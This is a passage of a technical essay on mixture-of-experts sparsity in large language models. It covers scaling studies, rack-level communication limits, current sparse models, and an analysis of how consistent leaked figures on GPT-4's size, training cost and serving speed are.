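These comparisons allow the sparse model more memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues also compared models with equal memory. They trained one dense and two sparse models, each with 1.1 billion total parameters, using the same amount of compute. The sparse models had two and four experts and used one per token. Because they had fewer active parameters, the same compute trained them on more text, and both reached a lower prediction error than the dense model. In use, they also needed 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token, respectively. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a sparse model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal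 dense model of the same total size if its training tokens increase in proportion to its number of experts, so a model with four experts would need four times as many tokens as the dense model.

The advantage at equal memory eventually disappears as the budget grows. The table gives the best number of experts, according to Ludziejewski and colleagues' formula, for three machines: a consumer graphics card with 24 GB, one H100 with 80 GB, and the eight-H100 server with 640 GB. One expert means a dense model.

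| Training budget, FLOP | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

When compute is plentiful and memory is fixed, using more of the parameters for every token works better. The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments, but Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found the same pattern in separate experiments at Apple. With total parameters fixed, the best sparsity fell as the training budget rose. Sparser models always did better for the same compute when total parameters were unlimited.

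Prediction error may somewhat overstate the abilities of sparse models. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same error and found that the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, though not on tests of world knowledge or language understanding. They suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token, and found that writing out intermediate reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also reports that reasoning performance does not always improve as sparsity increases, and cites earlier evidence that extra experts help memorization more than reasoning.

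Sarkar and colleagues asked how sparse a model should be if a developer has a fixed cluster for a fixed time, rather than a fixed number of operations. They trained about 150 sparse models, with up to 79 billion total parameters, and combined the results with measurements of how fast real chips run different designs. When they counted only operations, they too found that sparser was always better, up to a sparsity factor of about 50. But sparser models ran more slowly. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per operation as the densest one they compared. When they accounted for that time, the best sparsity factor was between about 12 and 27, with no clear trend as the cluster or the training time grew.

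That range comes from predictions for clusters of 128 to 1,024 chips and depends on Amazon's hardware and software. To check the predictions, the team trained four of the designs, with up to 250 billion parameters. The measured utilizations were in the predicted order but differed by less than predicted.

### Fitting the experts onto one rack

Part of the slowdown comes from moving tokens between experts. Operators usually spread a layer's experts over many chips. In Pope's example, 64 of the 72 chips in a Blackwell rack each hold four of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek layer. The router may send a token on any chip to experts on any other, and the results must come back before the next layer can start. Engineers call this all-to-all communication.

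Spreading a layer's experts over many chips suits a scale-up domain, because links between racks are typically about eight times slower than links within a rack. If an operator splits the experts evenly over two racks, about half of the traffic has to cross the slow links, and the whole layer has to wait for it. Pope concludes that the size of a rack limits the size of an expert layer. Sarkar and colleagues measured a similar effect on servers with eight chips each. Spreading the experts over more chips raised utilization as long as they stayed within one server, and lowered it when they spanned several.

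The whole model can still be larger than one rack if the operator puts different layers on different racks, an arrangement called pipelining. A token then crosses between racks only once for each group of layers, whereas inside a rack it travels to several experts and back in every layer. By Pope's estimate,

time on fast links / time on slow links = (1/8) × 2 × K × layers per rack

If each token uses eight experts and each rack holds only one layer, the ratio is 2, so the slow links are not the bottleneck. Pipelining therefore removes the limit on total parameters.

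This matters for an explanation of recent AI progress that the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to Pope in the April 2026 lecture. GPT-4, released in 2023, was rumored to have over a trillion parameters, but much larger models had appeared only in the previous six months. The host asked whether developers had been waiting for racks like Blackwell's, with enough memory to hold a five-trillion-parameter model and its users' KV caches.

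Pope agreed that larger scale-up domains were "a huge unlock", and later in the lecture he attributed this to bandwidth rather than memory capacity. Pipelining can also provide enough memory for the parameters, but a larger domain lets the system read them faster, which a longer pipeline does not.

Five trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 2.5 TB. They would fit on a pipeline of four H100 servers, with almost no room left for caches. Reading them would take 93 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 11 tokens per second. A single Blackwell rack could read them in 4.3 milliseconds, fast enough for 230 tokens per second. So a developer could have served such a model in 2023, but only at about the speed an ordinary person reads, which is too slow for long chains of reasoning.

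This makes the explanation plausible for companies that relied on Nvidia's servers. It works less well for Google, whose chips have had large scale-up domains for much longer. Pope said he could not tell how much of Google's recent progress came from that advantage and how much from better model design or data.

### Sparsity in current models

Nearly all of the largest models with published sizes are now mixtures of experts. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists DeepSeek-V3 at 671 billion total parameters, which Pope rounds to 700 billion, and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that 104 billion of Kimi K3's parameters are active. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page also lists 2.8 trillion total parameters for Kimi K3's successor. The table includes Llama 3.1, a dense model, for comparison.

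| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity factor | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1 | 0.2 TB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10 | 0.28 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 0.34 TB |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 23 | 0.27 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 1.4 TB |
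| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 | 0.5 TB |

Most of the sparse models are in or near the range of 12 to 27 that Sarkar and colleagues calculated. Even Kimi K3, which has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1, uses about a quarter as many for each token.

Marin is the best documented of them, because its developers publish their experiments and code. They finished the main training run on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a December deadline. Each token goes through 8 of 384 experts and 2 shared experts. By the six-operations rule, training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, although Marin has more parameters in total and was trained on more text.

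Dial writes that the chip utilization the team could achieve shaped the design more than learning efficiency or inference speed did. If the training run took the planned 80 days, it used roughly a fifth of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. That is better than the 12% in Sarkar and colleagues' example, but only about half of what Meta achieved with a dense model.

The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their main models, so only outside accounts are available. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Dylan Patel said that OpenAI's models are "much more sparse" and that Anthropic's are "still sparse but more dense in general". He gave no figures, and his account is unconfirmed. He also said that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, was slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3. If so, OpenAI's main model had shrunk since GPT-4, which would be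 equally consistent with the servers of the time limiting model size and with a wish to cut costs.

Patel linked the difference in sparsity to hardware. Nvidia's fast links join 72 chips through switches, so any chip can reach any other directly. Google's join about 8,000, but data must pass through other chips. Developers design their experts to suit one of these networks. By Patel's account, DeepSeek designed V3's experts for Nvidia's H100 generation and V4's for Blackwell and a Huawei chip, and its models run badly on Google's chips. He thinks that Google's chips could become a terrible choice for OpenAI because of how its models are developing, and that Nvidia's could be an equally bad choice for training Anthropic's models.

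## What is known about GPT-4, and how the essay's claim compares

OpenAI seems never to have published GPT-4's size or design. Accounts of them come from rumor, a leaked article and remarks by Nvidia, which supplied the chips. Most describe a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters. If that is right, OpenAI built a larger model than the trillion-parameter dense one in Patel's calculation and trained it with less than a fifth of the compute.

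### What the essay said about GPT-4

In the free part of the January essay, Patel promises to cover techniques "that OpenAI will use in GPT 4", but names none. He says only that researchers had presented them at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that Google, Anthropic and many other companies would use them too. His only hint at a mixture of experts is a promise to discuss "dense vs. sparse models" in later articles.

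Patel's later remarks are more specific. In July 2023, he and Wong wrote that the essay had revealed "what OpenAI is doing at a high-level for GPT-4's architecture". In the subscribers' part of the same article, they referred readers who did not know what a mixture of experts was to the January essay. Later that year, Patel said on the Latent Space podcast episode *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, "I talked about mixture of experts in January", and added that people hadn't really noticed. A saved link to Patel's essay points to a section labelled "sparsity".

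The essay therefore very likely named mixture of experts as part of GPT-4's design. But apart from the link, the evidence is Patel's own later statement. Only subscribers can check whether he gave a number of experts or a total size in January, and how sure he was.

The essay was also less of a forecast than its title suggests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model "finished training in August of 2022", five months before Patel published. OpenAI could still change how it ran and fine-tuned GPT-4, but the parameter count and basic design were almost certainly settled by then. If Patel described the design correctly, that is better evidence of good sources than of foresight.

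### Reports of GPT-4's size and design

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer that predicts the next token, and that its training data included public and licensed text. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and further details of its data, citing competition and safety. The report says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it doesn't give the amount of compute for either. Patel and Wong rejected the safety explanation and argued that OpenAI kept the design secret because competitors could copy it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in an index that grades AI developers on transparency, still gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of the size of GPT-4's training data.

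Some outsiders guessed the design within weeks. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated that a dense model of the size it inferred would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, but the largest published dataset had only 1.4 trillion. It therefore speculated that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts, with a base model of around 1.1 trillion parameters and a more realistic 2 trillion tokens. The design matches the later leak, but the leaked token count is more than six times the paper's figure.

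Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* stated on 24 March 2023 that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters. The reporters had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, but they gave no source for that figure.

The first detailed claim came in June from George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, he described GPT-4 as an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in total, and said that it performs 16 inferences. The hosts warned that this discussion was "mostly rumor". Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). He added that people pass such information around but no one wants to say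 it aloud.

Patel and Wong published by far the fullest account of GPT-4 on 10 July 2023. The details were for subscribers, but copies were online within a day. According to their account, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Every token goes through two of the experts and about 55 billion shared parameters in the attention blocks. OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, a total that includes repeats, because it used the text twice and the computer code four times. They also reported that OpenAI runs the model on clusters of 128 chips.

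Patel and Wong also gave reasons for GPT-4's small number of experts. Research had found lower prediction error with 64 to 128 experts, but they thought a model with so many might be harder to train reliably and would need even more users to run efficiently. Later models were sparser, with sparsity factors of 10 to 31 in the previous section's table, compared with a reported 6.6 for GPT-4.

In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a keynote slide with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model labelled only "GPT-MoE". AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) paraphrases him as saying that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, whereas AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (2024) reports him saying that the largest current model has 1.8 trillion. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) quotes a post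 in which Jim Fan, an Nvidia research manager and former OpenAI intern, wrote "GPT-4-1.8T". OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure.

### How far the reports are independent

The agreement on 1.8 trillion is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone may have been repeating the same information. Chintala's reply suggests that this was true of Hotz's figures. Hotz's version also looks like a garbled form of the one in the July article. Two experts of 111 billion parameters make 222 billion, so his "220 billion" could be the expert parameters that each token uses, and his 16 inferences could be the 16 experts. This conjecture would explain why the two accounts give almost the same total but disagree about the parts.

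Patel and Wong wrote that they gathered their information "from many sources", which they did not name. They hedged some of it with "we believe", "allegedly" and "we hear", and they were not sure they believed a rumor they reported about one technique.

Nvidia's remarks are the best corroboration, though Huang and Fan might have used the leaked figure. Nvidia sold chips to OpenAI and worked closely with it, so Nvidia's staff were in a position to know the real number, and the company had little reason to put a false figure about a major customer on stage. But the leaked figure had been public for eight months by then, and Nvidia needed a plausible large model to show off its new hardware.

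Huang's other numbers don't show whether the model is sparse or dense. According to AnandTech, he said that a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 30 billion seconds to train it. That is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, about 40% more than the July article gives. This total would fit a sparse model with 277 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, but it would fit a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters and under 3 trillion tokens equally well.

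Later technical work repeats the leak without adding to it. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study of data center design, models GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts, and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed these figures. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the leaked figure, but labels the estimate low-precision. It derives the estimate from the number of chips and the length of the training run, neither of which OpenAI has published, so these inputs must also come from outside reports.

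The evidence that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with roughly 1.8 trillion parameters is therefore good, though circumstantial. The finer details, such as the 13 trillion training tokens and the two experts per token, come only from the July article.

### Whether the leaked figures fit together

One test of a leak is whether its numbers agree with each other. The table compares Patel and Wong's figures with values calculated from their other figures.

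| | Patel and Wong | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.8 trillion | 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1.83 trillion |
| Active parameters | 280 billion | 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion = 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilization of 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days | 32% to 36% | 32% to 35% |
| Cost at $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | $54 to $60 million |
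| Operations to produce one token | 560 trillion | 2 × 277 billion = 554 billion |

The match on training compute is almost exact, but Patel and Wong probably calculated that figure from the parameters and tokens with the same six-operations rule. Utilization is a better test because it compares the model's size and training text with separate figures, the number of chips and the length of the run. If either pair of figures had been wrong by a factor of four, the implied utilization would have been above 100% or below 10%. It is somewhat below the 38% to 43% that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, which is plausible for an older and larger cluster. Patel and Wong attributed the low utilization to frequent failures, slow links between parts of the cluster, and chips waiting for work from other stages.

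The figure for operations per token is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A reader pointed out the error in a comment on the article, and it doesn't affect the other figures.

Patel and Wong wrote that GPT-4 fell far short of Chinchilla-optimal and would have needed twice as many tokens, which is harder to reconcile with the reported figures. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-4 would need 37 trillion tokens based on its total parameter count, nearly three times what OpenAI reportedly used, or 5.5 trillion based on its active count, less than half. Neither count gives the factor of two, and the Chinchilla experiments don't settle which to use because they used dense models.

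### What the training run cost

The $63 million covers only the chips for the final run, at $1 an hour per chip rather than the $1.50 Patel had used in January. At $1.50, the same 54 to 60 million chip-hours would cost $81 to $90 million. On the later podcast, Patel said that OpenAI had used 20,000 A100s, or slightly more, and agreed that $500 million was a fair total including data and other expenses.

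Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. He did not say what this included, so his figure is compatible with both of Patel's, though it suggests that $63 million understates what OpenAI spent to produce the model.

GPT-4's training run soon became much cheaper to repeat. Patel and Wong estimated in July 2023 that about 8,192 H100s could do it in 55 days for $21.5 million. Their estimate was optimistic because it requires 56% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, well above the rate Meta achieved on the same chips a year later. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single site could complete over 20 runs of that scale a month.

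### GPT-4 and the wall for dense models

GPT-4 comes closest to breaking past Patel's wall in its total parameter count, but 1.8 trillion is still within his range for dense models. It uses 277 billion parameters per token, about half as many as Google's dense PaLM.

A dense model of GPT-4's full size, trained on the same 13 trillion tokens, would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6.6 times GPT-4's compute. At the same price and utilization, training would have cost roughly $400 million. It would also have occupied the same 25,000 chips for 20 to 22 months, which might have been the greater obstacle. Training the model on 37 trillion tokens, in line with the Chinchilla ratio, would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $1 billion at the January essay's prices.

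OpenAI could probably have found $400 million, so sparsity mainly made a model of this size cheaper and faster to train, rather than making it possible at all. The model was less capable than a dense one with 1.8 trillion parameters would have been, because each parameter in a sparse model contributes less.

With the compute it used for GPT-4, OpenAI could instead have trained a Chinchilla-optimal dense model of about 420 billion parameters. Less than two years after GPT-4 finished training, Meta trained a dense model of nearly that size, Llama 3.1, using 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute. This counts against Hotz's explanation that developers turn to mixtures when they are "out of ideas" and can't make a single model larger than 220 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, a dense model, was already more than twice that size.

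### Whether sparsity explains GPT-4's speed

Patel and Wong observed in July 2023 that OpenAI was running a model of over a trillion parameters on A100s, producing text at human reading speed and charging only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. "That's because it is sparse", they wrote. Patel repeated the point in a Semafor interview that month, saying that a model using all of its trillion parameters would be too expensive and too slow for a reader.

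The leaked figures can be used to check this, although the result is calculated from unconfirmed numbers, not measured. According to Patel and Wong, the 128 chips form a pipeline of 16 groups of eight, and every token passes through the groups in turn. The time to read the parameters is therefore the number of bytes read divided by the bandwidth of one group, which is about 16 TB/s for eight 80 GB A100s. The table applies the earlier formula for the share of experts that a batch uses.

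| Conversations processed together | Share of experts read | Tokens per second for each user, 16 bits | The same at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 29 | 58 |
| 4 | 41% | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 66% | 6.6 | 13 |
| 32 | 99% | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 250 or more | 100% | 4.4 | 8.7 |

For a single user, sparsity does what Patel and Wong claimed. The system reads 277 billion parameters for each token instead of 1.83 trillion, which raises its upper limit from 4.4 to 29 tokens per second, faster than almost anyone reads. But they wrote that OpenAI regularly served batches of over 4,000 conversations. Even if those were spread over the 16 groups, each group would process about 250 at a time and read every expert. At 16 bits, each user would then get at most 4.4 tokens per second, which is the same limit as for a dense model of that size and a little slower than an average person reads.

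These figures are also best cases. Many of OpenAI's A100s may have been the 40 GB version, which has about a fifth less bandwidth. The table also leaves out the KV cache and the overhead that Patel and Wong thought would at least halve the speed.

So if OpenAI reached reading speed with large batches, it must have used something besides sparsity. Storing the parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 would double the limit to 8.7 tokens per second, just above the July article's lower target of 8.33. Patel and Wong gave the memory needed at both precisions but didn't say which one OpenAI used.

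Another candidate is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens for each reading of its parameters. Patel and Wong heard this rumor from "some reliable folks" but doubted it. They suggested that OpenAI might use the method for about four tokens at a time. For a batch of 250 conversations, reading the parameters takes about 229 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token per conversation takes about 55, so the chips would have just enough time to check four tokens per conversation during each reading. OpenAI could also have run smaller batches than those described in the leak and accepted a higher cost.

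Sparsity is a better explanation for the price. On A100s with 16-bit numbers, the break-even batch is about 156 conversations for a dense model and about 1,030 for GPT-4. With 1,000 conversations in each batch, GPT-4 could approach 4.4 tokens per second per conversation. A dense model of the same size would reach only about 0.7, because every token would need 6.6 times as much arithmetic. OpenAI could therefore spread each read of the parameters across far more paying users.

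Patel and Wong estimated the cost of running GPT-4 on A100s at "$0.0049 cents" per 1,000 tokens, but they must have meant dollars. At $1 per chip-hour, the figure in cents would require 128 chips to produce about 725,000 tokens per second, ten times what the chips' peak arithmetic speed allows. The figure in dollars implies about 7,250 tokens per second and makes GPT-4's price about twelve times the cost of the chips. But that output would give each user fewer than two tokens per second if 4,000 conversations shared it, so the leaked cost and batch size can't both describe a cluster that generates text at reading speed.
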